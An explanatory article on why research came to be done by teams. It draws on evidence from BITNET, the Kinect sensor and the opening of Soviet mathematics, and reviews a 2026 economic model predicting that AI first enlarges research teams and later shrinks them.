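# Generative AI and the division of labour in research teams

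## Why research came to be done by teams

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images and other material on request. Its most widely used form is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can write, summarise, program and answer questions. Researchers now use LLMs to read the literature, analyse data and draft papers, work they used to divide among themselves. This raises the question of whether a researcher still needs a coauthor if an LLM can do the coauthor's share.

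The substitution view is that AI takes over tasks that coauthors used to do, so a paper needs fewer people. The acceleration view is that AI makes research cheaper, so projects, teams and author lists grow. Which view is closer to the truth depends a good deal on why researchers formed teams. Team science, or research that several people carry out and publish together, became the norm only in the twentieth century and is still not the norm in some fields.

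### The long rise of coauthorship

In 1900, papers with one listed author made up 87% of publications in the natural and medical sciences and 97% in the social sciences and humanities. By 2011, these shares had fallen to 7% and 38%. Rull, in *Does solo publication still make sense?* (2025), takes these figures from an earlier count by Vincent Larivière and colleagues. He advises more caution with the figures for the social sciences and humanities because the database covers those fields less fully.

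In the best-known account of the change, published in 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi analysed 19.9 million papers. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Over the same period, the share of papers written by teams rose from 17.5% to 51.5% in the social sciences and from 19% to 57% in mathematics. In the arts and humanities, single authors still wrote more than 90% of papers. Expensive equipment such as particle accelerators explains why physicists work in large groups, but it does not explain why mathematicians, who need no laboratory, started to work in pairs.

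Team papers also drew more citations than solo papers, and the gap widened. In science and engineering they received 1.7 times as many citations in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s solo papers were more likely to be among the most cited, but by the end of the period a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach a thousand citations. Teams have more members to cite their own work, but when Wuchty and colleagues removed self-citations, the advantage shrank by only 5 to 10%.

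The share of publications in the Scopus database with a single author fell from 21.4% in 2001 to 10.8% in 2017, according to Times Higher Education's *Authorship* (2019). In 2017, solo authors wrote about 78% of publications in history, 28.1% in economics and 2.4% in organic chemistry. Thelwall and Maflahi (2022), in *Research coauthorship 1900–2020*, found that the average number of authors had risen in all 332 of Scopus's narrow fields, and saw no sign of a slowdown.

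The fall in solo papers has not followed a straight line, though. Rull describes the decline since 2000, on the basis of work by Praus, as exponential decay:

SP(t) = SP(0) · e^(−kt)

Here SP(0) is the starting level, t is the number of years and k is the rate of decline. In chemical engineering, metallurgy and nanoscience, k is between 0.075 and 0.113, so solo papers halve every six to nine years. In sociology, law, history and theatre, k is below 0.010, so halving takes about seventy years or longer. A curve of this shape flattens as it approaches zero, so a slower fall in recent years is not by itself evidence that anything new has happened.

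### Specialists and the cost of combining them

Jones, who wrote the 2007 count with two colleagues, offered an explanation that fits mathematics as well as physics. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) starts from the fact that knowledge accumulates, so each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by mastering a narrower area. Either way, each of them can do less alone, and they rely on teamwork to cover the ground that one person used to cover. Jones called this the burden of knowledge and drew a gloomy conclusion about economic growth, because innovation gets harder if every innovator trains for longer and masters less. Economists have since tested the idea on the sudden opening of Soviet mathematics to the West.

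The burden of knowledge explains why researchers need partners, but not how many they need. The usual starting point for explaining team size is an older, more general model of work by the economists Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*. In their model, a product requires a long series of tasks, all of them necessary, so the worst-supplied task limits output. A team of n identical people splits the tasks evenly, so each person does 1/n of them. People who concentrate on fewer tasks get better at them, because they practise more and have more reason to invest in the skill. Output per person, B, therefore rises with n, and it also depends on H, the general knowledge available.

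If that were all, everyone in the market would belong to one enormous team. What stops this is coordination cost, the time and effort that people spend on working together rather than on the work itself. Members of a large team have more reason to shirk, since each gets a smaller part of the proceeds. They can hold one another up, and they misunderstand one another more often. Becker and Murphy write this cost per person as C(n), which also rises with n, and net output per person is then

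y = B(H, n) − C(n)

The best team size is the point at which one more member adds as much to the gains from specialising as to the losses from meetings and misunderstandings. A smaller team gives up some of those gains, while in a larger team the added losses exceed the added gains.

Becker and Murphy give everyday examples. Most paediatricians would learn more about each common childhood disease by specialising, but they treat them all because parents often do not know what is wrong with a child and would otherwise have to visit several doctors to find out. Some doctors do specialise in childhood cancer or liver disease, because treating these requires so much knowledge. Historians could each study only a few years, but they would then have to consult colleagues constantly about the years on either side. Some economists who work on legal questions take a law degree, which saves them some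 of the trouble of coordinating with a lawyer.

Becker and Murphy assume that general knowledge, H, makes specialised training more productive. As H grows, an extra specialist adds more, so the best team size rises. Jones reaches the same conclusion by a somewhat different argument, in which people specialise because they cannot learn everything, whereas in Becker and Murphy's they do so because specialising has become more rewarding.

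Both views of AI fit the same equation. If an LLM gives an economist a passable knowledge of the law, a lawyer would add less to the project, and the best team gets smaller. An LLM can also lower C by translating messages, merging drafts and documenting code, which makes the best team larger. The theory alone does not determine which effect is stronger, and the balance may well differ between a mathematician and a hospital research group.

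### What an author list records

Some author lists have grown for reasons that have little to do with producing research. A gift authorship goes to someone who did not contribute, perhaps a senior colleague or a friend. Giulio Marini, a researcher at University College London, told Times Higher Education that research assessment had arguably encouraged "contrived co-authorship", in which people who did very little are named as authors because they need publications. Five researchers who each write one paper alone have one publication apiece, but if they put all five names on every paper, each has five. Many national assessment systems do not divide the credit by the number of authors. Rull describes groups that take turns in this way and also cite one another's papers.

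Authorship customs have changed too. Larivière suggested to the same magazine that people who make technical contributions now become authors where they once did not. A laboratory head is often listed last as leader or grant holder, sometimes without having worked on the study. Funding programmes that require or reward collaboration also encourage longer author lists. These practices probably do not account for the whole rise, since Wuchty and colleagues found it in fields with widely different authorship and funding customs, but they make a longer author list weak evidence that more people did the work.

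The author list also leaves out colleagues who commented on a draft and, often, technicians and assistants, who may be mentioned only in the acknowledgements or not at all. It leaves out software too. A solo paper has one listed human author, whatever help that author had from people or machines, so the number of authors doesn't change when a researcher replaces an unlisted assistant with an LLM. It also doesn't change if a coauthor stays on the paper but hands the programming to a machine and spends the time on something else.

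Many journals have authors declare who did what using CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy. Thelwall and Maflahi list its 14 roles. Two cover planning the study (conceptualization and methodology), and six cover carrying it out (investigation, software, data curation, formal analysis, validation and visualization). Another four cover running and paying for it (supervision, project administration, resources and funding acquisition), and the last two are writing the first draft and revising it. These declarations are much more useful for studying AI than counts of names, because researchers can check whether fewer people now declare software or drafting, which AI can take on, while as many as before declare supervision or funding.

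CRediT has its own weaknesses. Authors supply the declarations, and people overestimate their own share of joint work. Rull also objects that the person who supplied a reagent may receive the same credit as the person who had the idea. A change in declared roles could reflect a change in the work or in what authors think they ought to declare, and readers cannot tell which from the form alone.

There is a further trap in the numbers, and it is purely statistical. The average number of authors can rise while solo papers become more common. Take an invented journal that publishes ten papers a year:

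| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Authors on each paper | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 10, 18 |
| Solo papers | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Mean number of authors | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Median number of authors | 4 | 3.5 |
| Geometric mean | 3.5 | 3.2 |

Solo papers have tripled, and the mean number of authors per paper has risen by a quarter. Two large collaborations pulled the mean up, while the typical paper has slightly fewer authors than before. Either figure alone could therefore mislead, by suggesting that the lone researcher has returned or that teams are still growing.

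Real data contain far more extreme cases. The ATLAS collaboration in particle physics has published articles with 2,862 authors, and a few of these can distort the mean for a whole field. Thelwall and Maflahi therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the author counts and then converts the result back, so that giant teams weigh less. On that measure, the average in 2020 ranged from 1.6 authors in the arts and humanities to 6 in immunology and microbiology. The choice of measure matters more now that some counts show solo papers recovering after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Solo papers can recover while large teams keep growing, so a claim about "team size" needs to specify whether it describes small teams or large ones.

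### Whether small teams do more original work

If AI changes the size of teams, it may also change the kind of research they produce. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans argued in *Nature* in 2019 that large teams develop existing ideas while small teams disrupt them. They studied papers, patents and software, and *The Scientist* reported that the pattern held after controlling for discipline, year and author. The finding made it seem that funders ought to protect solo work and small groups.

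The claim rests on a measure called the disruption index. It looks at the later papers that cite a given paper, and at whether they also cite the older work on which that paper built:

DI = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B the number that cite both, and N_R the number that cite the references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later researchers cited the paper instead of its predecessors, which Wu, Wang and Evans take as a sign that it opened a new direction.

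Other researchers, using different data and controls, found that disruption rises slightly with team size. In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025; journal version 2026) tried to find out why the answers conflicted. They analysed 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005 in 320 ways, one for every combination of the disputed choices. Larger teams had significantly lower disruption scores in 222 of these analyses and significantly higher scores in 38. Leibel and Bornmann then discarded the analyses they considered hard to defend, such as those that ignored differences between individual authors or followed citations for only five years, which is too short for small teams' work because it takes longer to gain recognition. Small teams had higher disruption scores in 58 of the remaining 60.

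However, the effect was tiny. On average, a team of seven scored about 5% of a standard deviation below a team of two, while the gap between a highly disruptive author, at the 90th percentile, and the median author was 30%. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2026), LMU Munich's summary of the published article, describes the finding as robust but too small to support far-reaching policy advice.

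Even the direction of the link between team size and disruption is now in doubt. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, point out that larger teams cite more references, which mechanically lowers a paper's score on the standard disruption index because later papers that cite it are more likely to cite one of its references too. When they randomly deleted references from team papers until the lists were as long as those of solo papers, the small-team advantage became a disadvantage. They also built a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time. This index identified prize-winning and other celebrated papers better than the standard one did, and disruption measured this way rose with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

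Leibel and Bornmann had anticipated part of this argument and were unsure about it. A short reference list may itself be a sign of original work, because someone with a really new idea has less to cite, so correcting for its length could remove some of the originality being studied. That objection applies to the deletion exercise, which Huang and Xie do not present as proof of cause. It is weaker against their new index, which leaves the reference lists unchanged. For now, the case that small teams are a special source of new directions looks weak, and a fall in team size would be a poor reason to expect more original science.

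## How earlier research technologies changed teams

In Becker and Murphy's equation, AI could make the best team either larger or smaller. Earlier shocks to research offer some evidence of what happens in practice, and economists have studied three of them closely: the spread of a university computer network called BITNET in the 1980s, the release of a cheap motion sensor in 2010, and the opening of Soviet mathematics to the rest of the world around 1990. Each was a natural experiment, an outside event that affected some people more, or sooner, than others. Comparing the two groups helps separate the event's effect from the growth in coauthorship that was happening almost everywhere.

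### BITNET and cheaper communication

BITNET let academics send email, join mailing lists and exchange data files. The City University of New York and Yale connected first, in May 1981. The network had 66 institutions by 1984 and 225 by 1990. In *Restructuring Research* (2006; journal version 2008), Agrawal and Goldfarb used the different dates when institutions joined to study who began to work with whom once communication became easier.

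Agrawal and Goldfarb collected 16,495 papers published from 1981 to 1991 in seven leading electrical engineering journals and noted which of 270 American universities, forming 36,315 possible pairs, had published together. They compared the change in collaboration after both members of a pair had joined BITNET with the change over the same years in pairs where one or both had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that collaboration would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the network, so any extra change in the connected pairs counts as BITNET's effect.

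Once both universities had joined BITNET, they were about 40% more likely to publish together in a given year, after adjusting for changes in each university's research spending, doctorates, postdoctoral researchers and output of papers without outside partners. The starting point was very low, since on average only about 13 in every 10,000 pairs shared a paper in any one year. Collaboration did not rise when only one of the two had joined, which makes sense because a network is useful only if both people are on it. Nor did it rise before the connection. It started to increase a year afterwards and was much higher after two or three years. Even so, some universities may have joined because their researchers already wanted to collaborate, so Agrawal and Goldfarb write that BITNET "facilitated" collaboration rather than caused it.

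The gains were uneven. Agrawal and Goldfarb sorted the universities into three equal tiers by their earlier grants from the National Science Foundation. Pairs of top universities worked together no more than before, even though these universities did the most research and so had the most to collaborate on. Collaboration between top and middle-tier universities rose by 133%. The effect was several times larger when the two were within 100 kilometres of each other, like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area, so email seems to have worked best for people who could also meet.

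Agrawal and Goldfarb think BITNET allowed a new division of labour. Researchers at a top university could win the grants and run the lasers or robots, then send the data to someone at a less wealthy university who had the skill to analyse it but could not have paid for the experiment. They had no records of who did which task, though, and they acknowledge other explanations, such as that email made it easier to monitor a partner's work. They also traced the careers of researchers in 163 of the collaborations and found that many had once been at the same university, usually as professor and student, so BITNET probably helped partly by maintaining old working relationships.

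BITNET also helped new teams form. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, and that new teams produced most of the increase. New teams are not necessarily larger, however. Agrawal and Goldfarb counted only papers shared between universities, so a paper by five colleagues in one department did not count as a collaboration. An engineer who replaced a coauthor at the same university with one at another would have raised their measure without adding anyone to the paper.

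### Kinect and the motion-sensing specialist

Whereas BITNET carried data between researchers, Microsoft's Kinect took over part of the research work. It went on sale in November 2010 as an accessory for the Xbox 360 games console, and it tracked players' bodies so that they could play without a controller. Hackers soon released software that let it work with other devices, although Microsoft at first tried to stop them. Engineers could now get for about $150 what had previously cost them several thousand dollars. Neither Microsoft nor the researchers had expected this, so trends in research teams are unlikely to explain when it happened.

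*Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis, 2018) used the event to study which kinds of experts teams include. The fall in cost reduced the need for specialists in motion sensing, who would previously have been the best choice for a team. It also allowed specialists from other areas to join by collaborating with generalists, who have broader knowledge.

One researcher's career shows how a cheap tool can take an expert's place. He had worked on sound waves before Kinect, and afterwards he developed ways to detect seizures in infants from sound and video together. Before 2010, a project like this would have needed custom algorithms to turn camera images into three-dimensional movement data. He could have learned to write them, which might have taken years, or found a coauthor who already knew how.

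The Kinect sensor had much of a motion-tracking specialist's expertise built in. Specialists were as skilled as before, but a team with a Kinect now gained only the improvement they could make on the sensor's own tracking. For tracking a baby in an indoor cot, that improvement may be too small to justify another coauthor.

Other skills then became more valuable. When almost anyone can record movement, it is harder to know what to do with the recordings, which may take an expert in infant seizures or malaria. Such experts may not realise that a games accessory could help them. A generalist who knows something about both the technology and the expert's field is more likely to notice this and bring the expert in, which would explain why Teodoridis found generalists connecting specialists.

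*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) compares Kinect with statistical packages such as Stata and R. Without such packages, researchers have to learn the statistical techniques themselves or collaborate with someone who knows them. With the packages, they can use the techniques without doing either, and statisticians can move on to problems the software does not yet handle.

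Motion-sensing specialists seem to have adapted when Microsoft's Kinect automated part of their work. Furman and Teodoridis followed researchers in computer science and electrical engineering and estimated Kinect's effect by difference-in-differences. Specialists published more after Kinect, and on a wider range of subjects. Those who had concentrated most heavily on motion sensing gained more than other specialists. One adapted image-analysis algorithms to diagnose malaria and identify tumours. Academics have far more freedom than most workers to choose what they do next, so they may be able to stay in research after a machine takes over one of their tasks.

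In an earlier draft, *The Cost of Research Tools and the Direction of Innovation*, Furman and Teodoridis estimated that researchers from outside the area acquired 48% more new coauthors a year, or about one extra person, compared with 8% for specialists. These outsiders were people who took up motion sensing after Kinect appeared, and researchers who are quick to try a new tool may also be quick to find new partners. Their publications also rose by 70%, so they probably had no more new coauthors per paper than before. The evidence that Kinect changed whom researchers worked with is much stronger than the evidence that it changed team size.

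### Soviet mathematics and the burden of knowledge

The opening of Soviet mathematics gave researchers more to learn, and in this case economists measured team size. Until about 1990, the Soviet government restricted its mathematicians' travel, their publications abroad and their access to foreign journals. Most Western mathematicians did not read Russian, so they missed much of the Soviet work that was available. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in May 1990 that one problem had stumped him for twenty years. He had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, and then learned from a Soviet colleague that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on it.

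Compared with Americans, Soviet mathematicians had published most in integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations, and least in geometry, manifolds and commutative rings. If Jones was right about the burden of knowledge, teams should have grown faster after 1990 in the subfields where the Soviet Union had been strong, because researchers in those subfields suddenly had more to learn.

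Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, tested this on papers in theoretical mathematics from 1970 to 2010. They removed every paper with a Soviet author because Soviet mathematicians had become freer to work with foreigners, which would have enlarged teams by itself. Their main comparison covers 133,497 papers in the top three and bottom three subfields of the ranking.

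| | Mean authors per paper before 1990 | Mean authors per paper after 1990 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-rich subfields | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Soviet-poor subfields | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew in both groups, but dividing 1.33 by 1.23 gives 1.08, so they grew about 8% more where the Soviet Union had been strong. Agrawal and colleagues reached the same figure with a regression on individual papers:

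ln(authors) = β × (Soviet-rich × after 1990) + subfield effect + year effect + error

The term in brackets equals 1 for a paper in a Soviet-rich subfield after 1990 and 0 for any other paper. The subfield effect absorbs lasting differences between subfields, and the year effect absorbs anything that changed team size throughout mathematics, such as email. β measures the remaining difference in team size, which they estimated at 0.078, or about 8%. The estimate fell to about 5% when they compared the Soviet-rich subfields with all the others instead of only the bottom three.

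The timing fits the theory, although the response was slow. The gap in team size between the two groups was stable from 1971 to 1990 and then began to widen. It took about eight years to become statistically significant and was still growing in 2010.

Other evidence suggests that knowledge was the reason. Non-Soviet authors in the Soviet-rich subfields began to cite Soviet work more, especially when they wrote in larger teams. They also became more specialised, as the number of subject areas each had published in over the previous five years fell by 7% more than in the Soviet-poor subfields. When the same person was followed over time, the difference was only about 1%, so most of the specialisation seems to have come from changes in who was publishing rather than from established mathematicians narrowing their interests.

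Competition for jobs is a rival explanation, because mathematicians as well as ideas left the Soviet Union. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that Americans whose research overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive, and more of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. People in a tighter job market may write more joint papers simply to spread the risk of failure.

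To separate the two explanations, Agrawal and colleagues looked at Japan, which is strong in mathematics and has no documented influx of Soviet mathematicians. In Japanese journals, teams in the Soviet-rich subfields grew about 7% more than teams in other subfields, close to the worldwide difference. This makes competition for jobs a less likely explanation, but the job market for mathematicians is partly global, and Agrawal and colleagues do not rule it out.

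The extra 8% is about a quarter of the 33% growth in the Soviet-rich subfields. The rest may have come from cheaper communication, new authorship customs or the ordinary growth of knowledge, all of which affected both groups. Mathematicians also work in unusually small teams and need little equipment, so knowledge could explain less of the growth in a field such as particle physics. Decades of work may also be harder to absorb alone when it arrives all at once than when it arrives gradually. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), the published version, keeps the main conclusion that teams grew most where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest.

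### What the three cases imply for LLMs

An LLM makes communication easier, as BITNET did, and easier coordination favours larger teams. But BITNET was useful only if the other person had it too, whereas a researcher can use an LLM alone. An LLM can also analyse data, the task that researchers at middle-tier universities may have taken on for wealthier partners after BITNET arrived. It could therefore weaken some of the partnerships that easier communication made possible.

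In programming and statistics, an LLM is closer to Kinect. It reduces what a specialist adds, but whether the team shrinks depends on what else the project needs. Kinect handled only motion sensing, so a team that no longer needed a specialist in that field could still gain from a medical expert. An LLM has some competence in both fields, and if it is good enough at both, the team may recruit neither expert. Records of who did what on each paper can help show whether LLMs are replacing collaborators who have complementary skills.

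LLMs may also give researchers more to master, as the opening of Soviet mathematics did. They make unfamiliar fields and foreign-language papers easier to reach, and they add to the literature by speeding up research and writing, which favours bigger teams. But in 1990, mathematicians had to study the Soviet work themselves or find someone who had. An LLM that can explain a new result to an outsider removes some of that work, so the same increase in knowledge may require fewer extra people.

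These effects may not appear at the same time. Collaboration had risen markedly two or three years after universities joined BITNET, but the extra growth in team size in fields of mathematics where Soviet research had been strong took about eight years to become clear. If the effects of LLMs follow a similar timetable, author counts from the first four years after ChatGPT's release are more likely to reflect easier communication and the replacement of specialists than a heavier burden of knowledge.

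## A model in which AI first enlarges research teams and then shrinks them

The Kinect sensor did part of a specialist's job, and its low price also made new projects affordable. AI may do both on a much larger scale. In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026), an economist at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, combines the two effects in one economic model. In the model, teams grow while AI does part of the work and shrink when it does nearly all of it, so the acceleration view and the substitution view could each be right at a different time. Fourie also forecasts when teams will start to shrink and sets out what evidence would count against him. He is the paper's only author and produced it with the help of two AI coding tools, Claude Code and Codex.

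### Cost, scale and headcount

A laboratory in the model has one leader, who sets the direction and judges the results, and members, who run experiments, write code, collect data and work out proofs. Fourie calls the members' work "execution". Some of it is codifiable, so software can in principle do it. The rest needs a person no matter how good the software becomes, often because it involves handling physical things.

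Let q be the cost of a task when a member does it, p the cost when AI does it, and s the share of tasks that AI does. A unit of execution then costs

c = q − (q − p)s

As AI takes on more tasks, c falls and the laboratory does more research. The amount of execution it chooses is

X = C(β/c)^(1/(1−β))

C is the leader's ability. β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to execution. If β is 0.6, 1% more execution gives about 0.6% more output. Returns diminish because the leader has to divide their attention over more work. The laboratory therefore expands until another unit of execution would add only as much value as it costs, and the formula gives that stopping point.

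Members do whatever AI does not, so their number is

m = X(1 − s)

and the whole team is m plus the leader. When s rises, X goes up and 1 − s goes down. If r = p/q is the cost of AI relative to a person, headcount is highest when

s* = (β − r)/(β(1 − r))

Team size rises to a peak only if r is smaller than β. If AI costs more than β, it saves too little to pay for much extra research, and the team shrinks from the start.

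Teams grow early on because handing tasks to AI at that stage raises the amount of research by a larger percentage than it reduces the human share of the work. At Fourie's benchmark values of β = 0.6 and r = 0.10, giving AI the first 1% of tasks raises the amount of research by more than 2% and reduces the human share by only 1%. When AI already does 99% of the tasks, giving it half of the remainder raises the amount of research by 11% but halves the human share.

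### A worked example

Suppose that AI could in principle do every task, that a human task costs 1, and that the leader's ability is 10. The values for cost and ability only set the scale. A more able leader would have proportionally more team members at every stage, but team size would peak at the same point.

| Share of tasks AI does | Cost per unit (c) | Units of execution (X) | Members (m) | Total spending |
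|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| 92.6% | 0.167 | 245.9 | 18.2 | 41.0 |
| 99% | 0.109 | 710.9 | 7.1 | 77.5 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 881.8 | 0 | 88.2 |

The team is largest when AI does 0.5/0.54, or 92.6%, of the tasks. Even at 99%, the laboratory employs more than twice as many people as it did before AI, and it returns to its original size only when AI does about 99.7% of the tasks. Beyond that point, the team quickly shrinks to the leader alone.

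Now suppose that a tenth of the tasks will always need a person, so AI can never do more than 90% of them. The laboratory grows as before but stops just short of the peak, with 17.7 members, and never shrinks. Because the peak comes when AI does 92.6% of the tasks, teams grow towards a limit and stay there in any field where more than 7.4% of tasks will always need a person. If the share is just below 7.4%, teams shrink only a little after the peak. Even with a share of 2%, a laboratory that peaks at 18.2 members ends with 11.7, about four times as many as it started with.

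Under these values, researchers go back to working alone only where almost none of the work needs a second person. Fourie thinks mathematics has moved furthest in this direction, and points to single researchers who have used AI to settle open problems.

### No detectable response through 2025

The model predicts that teams will at first grow faster in fields with less physical work, because AI can take over more of their tasks. To test this, Fourie chose 30 fields and scored the abstracts of 120 articles from each for physical work. The articles were all from 2015 or 2019, before researchers had LLMs. Theory, simulation, software and the analysis of existing data scored 0; laboratory, clinical and field work scored 1; and a mixture scored 0.5. Algebra and theoretical computer science averaged 0, and organic chemistry averaged above 0.9.

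In the raw comparison, contrary to Fourie's prediction, average author counts grew about 7% more after 2022 in a fully physical field than in one with no physical work. But teams in physical fields had been growing faster for two decades. When Fourie allowed each field its own trend, the difference reversed to about 3% in favour of the less physical fields and was too small to distinguish from zero. Within fields, author counts grew about 4% more on computational papers than on physical ones, which could also be chance.

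He then followed 2,279 principal investigators, the researchers who lead laboratories, through 36,186 preprints on 13 servers. Preprints appear sooner than journal articles, so they should show a change earlier. He tested whether author counts on these investigators' papers changed differently as AI improved, depending on how physical their research had been before 2020. He compared each investigator with others in the same field and month. If the model is right about the early stage, the interaction, which measures this difference, should be negative. The estimate was 0.19, with a standard error of 0.26.

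That is the wrong sign, but the uncertainty is much larger than the estimate, with a 95% interval from about −0.32 to 0.70. If AI went from doing none of the codifiable tasks to doing all of them, that interval would allow author lists for researchers with the most physical work to become anywhere from 27% shorter to twice as long, relative to those for researchers with the least physical work. A provisional extension to June 2026 also showed no detectable effect, as did counts of the papers and authorships each investigator had per year.

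Fourie argues that it was too early for a response to appear. Only a fifth of the quantitative social scientists in a survey from early 2026 regularly used coding agents, and most of the surge in use had come since late December 2025. Teams also form well before their preprints appear, so he expects the first visible response in the second half of 2026 or later. This is reasonable, but it also means that the data through 2025 could hardly have counted against the model. They provide a baseline for later tests but don't support either a rise or a fall.

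### The forecasts and what would refute them

To put a date on the peak, Fourie needs to know how much of the codifiable work AI can do. He starts from a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes in half of its attempts. If this length is a hours and the median codifiable research task takes h hours, he assumes that AI can do a share a/(a + h) of such tasks. When the two lengths are equal, AI can do half of the tasks.

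Nobody knows h, β or r with any precision. Fourie let h range from 2 to 24 hours, β from 0.4 to 0.8 and r from 0.05 to 0.20, and calculated the peak for 20,000 random combinations. All the results below are for a team whose work is entirely codifiable.

| Assumption about the use of AI | Median date of the peak | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers use AI as soon as it is capable | 2027.2 | 2026.4 to 2028.1 |
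| Use and publication lag by 0.5 to 2 years | 2028.5 | 2027.4 to 2029.6 |
| The same lag, and use levels off at 80 to 100% of tasks | 2028.6, if there is a peak | 2027.5 to 2030.2 |

In the last case, a peak occurs in only half of the draws. The chance of a peak is 11% if use levels off at 80% of codifiable tasks, 42% at 90% and 79% at 95%. Fourie rules out a peak below 80%, but his own assumptions do not support this. If β is 0.4 and r is 0.20, both within his ranges, teams peak when AI does 62.5% of the work.

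Seven of the 30 fields have physical-work scores below the 7.4% line. Three are mathematical (algebra and number theory, geometry and topology, and statistics and probability), two are in computer science (theory and applications), and the others are statistical physics and political science. Fourie expects team size to peak first in these fields. Economics is just above the line, at 7.5%. Because the margin is so small, he applies the dated forecast only to the two fields that scored zero, algebra and number theory and theoretical computer science. Their last year of team growth would be 2027 if researchers adopted AI immediately, or 2028 with realistic delays.

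He plans to check this in the first half of 2030, using records up to the end of 2029. He will count a peak only if the following four quarters all have lower author counts and their average is lower by more than twice the standard error of the difference. If AI has taken over enough of the work by then and neither field shows a peak, at least one part of the argument is wrong. It could be the model, the conversion from software tasks to research tasks, the assumption that these fields have almost no irreducibly human work, or the link between staff and authors. It would count against the predicted order if a field with a lot of physical work peaked before the seven, and a second turning point would count against the single-peaked shape.

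The rule for deciding when AI has taken over enough of the work has a flaw. Fourie sets the threshold at 75% of codifiable tasks and argues that a missing peak would then be informative for at least 95% of his draws. But in 95% of the draws the peak comes later than 75%, so the model predicts no peak by that point. AI would have to do about 97% of the tasks before a missing peak contradicted 95% of the draws. If AI has not reached Fourie's threshold by 2030, the forecast stays open and he repeats the test later.

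### Budgets, prices and the people behind the author list

The growth phase depends on a large increase in spending. In the worked example, total spending rises almost fifteenfold between the start and the peak, because the laboratory pays for every piece of research worth more than it costs. Many laboratories, however, have a fixed grant. If spending stayed at 2.8, the number of members would fall from 2.8 to 2.5 when AI did half the tasks and to 1.2 when it did 92.6%. Under a fixed budget, headcount falls from the start at any positive price of AI below that of a person. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of AI-assisted work in which the amount of work is fixed, the best team size similarly drops from 100 people without AI to 18 with the most capable agents. Whether AI enlarges teams may therefore depend on whether funders respond to cheaper research by buying much more of it.

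Fourie also holds prices constant, and acknowledges that this matters. When AI gets cheaper relative to people, the peak moves closer to complete automation. If AI cost 1% as much as a person instead of 10%, the dividing line would fall from 7.4% to 0.7%, and some fields that were due to shrink would keep growing. A sharp fall in price could even make a shrinking team grow again, so headcount could have several peaks. In the example, a laboratory where AI does 99% of the tasks has 7 members, but would have 32 if the price of AI halved. Researchers' pay would probably change too. If every laboratory in a field tried to grow from three members to eighteen, there would not be enough trained researchers, and higher pay would hold back some of the growth.

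The single peak also depends on researchers never reducing their use of AI. If they adopted it widely and then used it less, perhaps because of errors or a journal's rules, headcount could rise or fall. Laboratories must also be able to hire immediately. Fourie estimates that METR's measure doubles about every four months. At the benchmark values, AI would then take under 15 months to go from doing half the codifiable tasks to the level at which headcount peaks, and a laboratory would have to triple in size in that time. Universities recruit doctoral students once a year and keep them for several years. A laboratory that hires slowly might never reach the predicted size, because AI would have taken over the work before the new people arrived.

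The number of authors per paper might not follow the model even if laboratory headcount did. Output in the model depends on the total amount of execution, not on how the leader divides it among projects. A laboratory with a leader and 18 other members could publish one paper with 19 authors or six papers with four authors each. Fourie recognises this, and adds that fellowships can keep people in a laboratory after their work is no longer needed.

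Perhaps a bigger difficulty is that the forecast that gives a date concerns the fields that least resemble the model. Papers in theoretical mathematics had fewer than two authors on average in the decades after 1990, and coauthors are often equals who both have ideas and check them. There may be no leader with a staff whose work AI could take over. A mathematician who stops writing with a colleague could be doing so because AI now supplies some of the judgment that Fourie assumes only the leader has.

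### Tasks that AI opens and tasks that it closes

In Fourie's model, laboratory members are interchangeable, so the model predicts how many people a team has but not which ones. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, address the question of which ones. They suppose that everyone has AI but that researchers differ in their other skills. AI can then "open" or "close" a task.

AI opens a task when people without narrow technical training become able to do it. In the social sciences, for example, AI that helps with causal inference (telling causes from correlations) could let many more researchers carry out empirical studies. AI closes a task when only people with rare skills can use the AI well. This may happen in theoretical physics if AI mainly helps those who can already formulate a good hypothesis, and others stop doing that part of the work.

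Researchers then move between tasks, and the least well-staffed task holds up the rest, much as in Becker and Murphy's model. In materials science, AI makes it easier to design new compounds, but someone still has to make them in a laboratory. If too many people move into design, synthesis becomes the bottleneck. Opening a task can therefore remove a specialist from one team and create a need for another specialist elsewhere in the same project.

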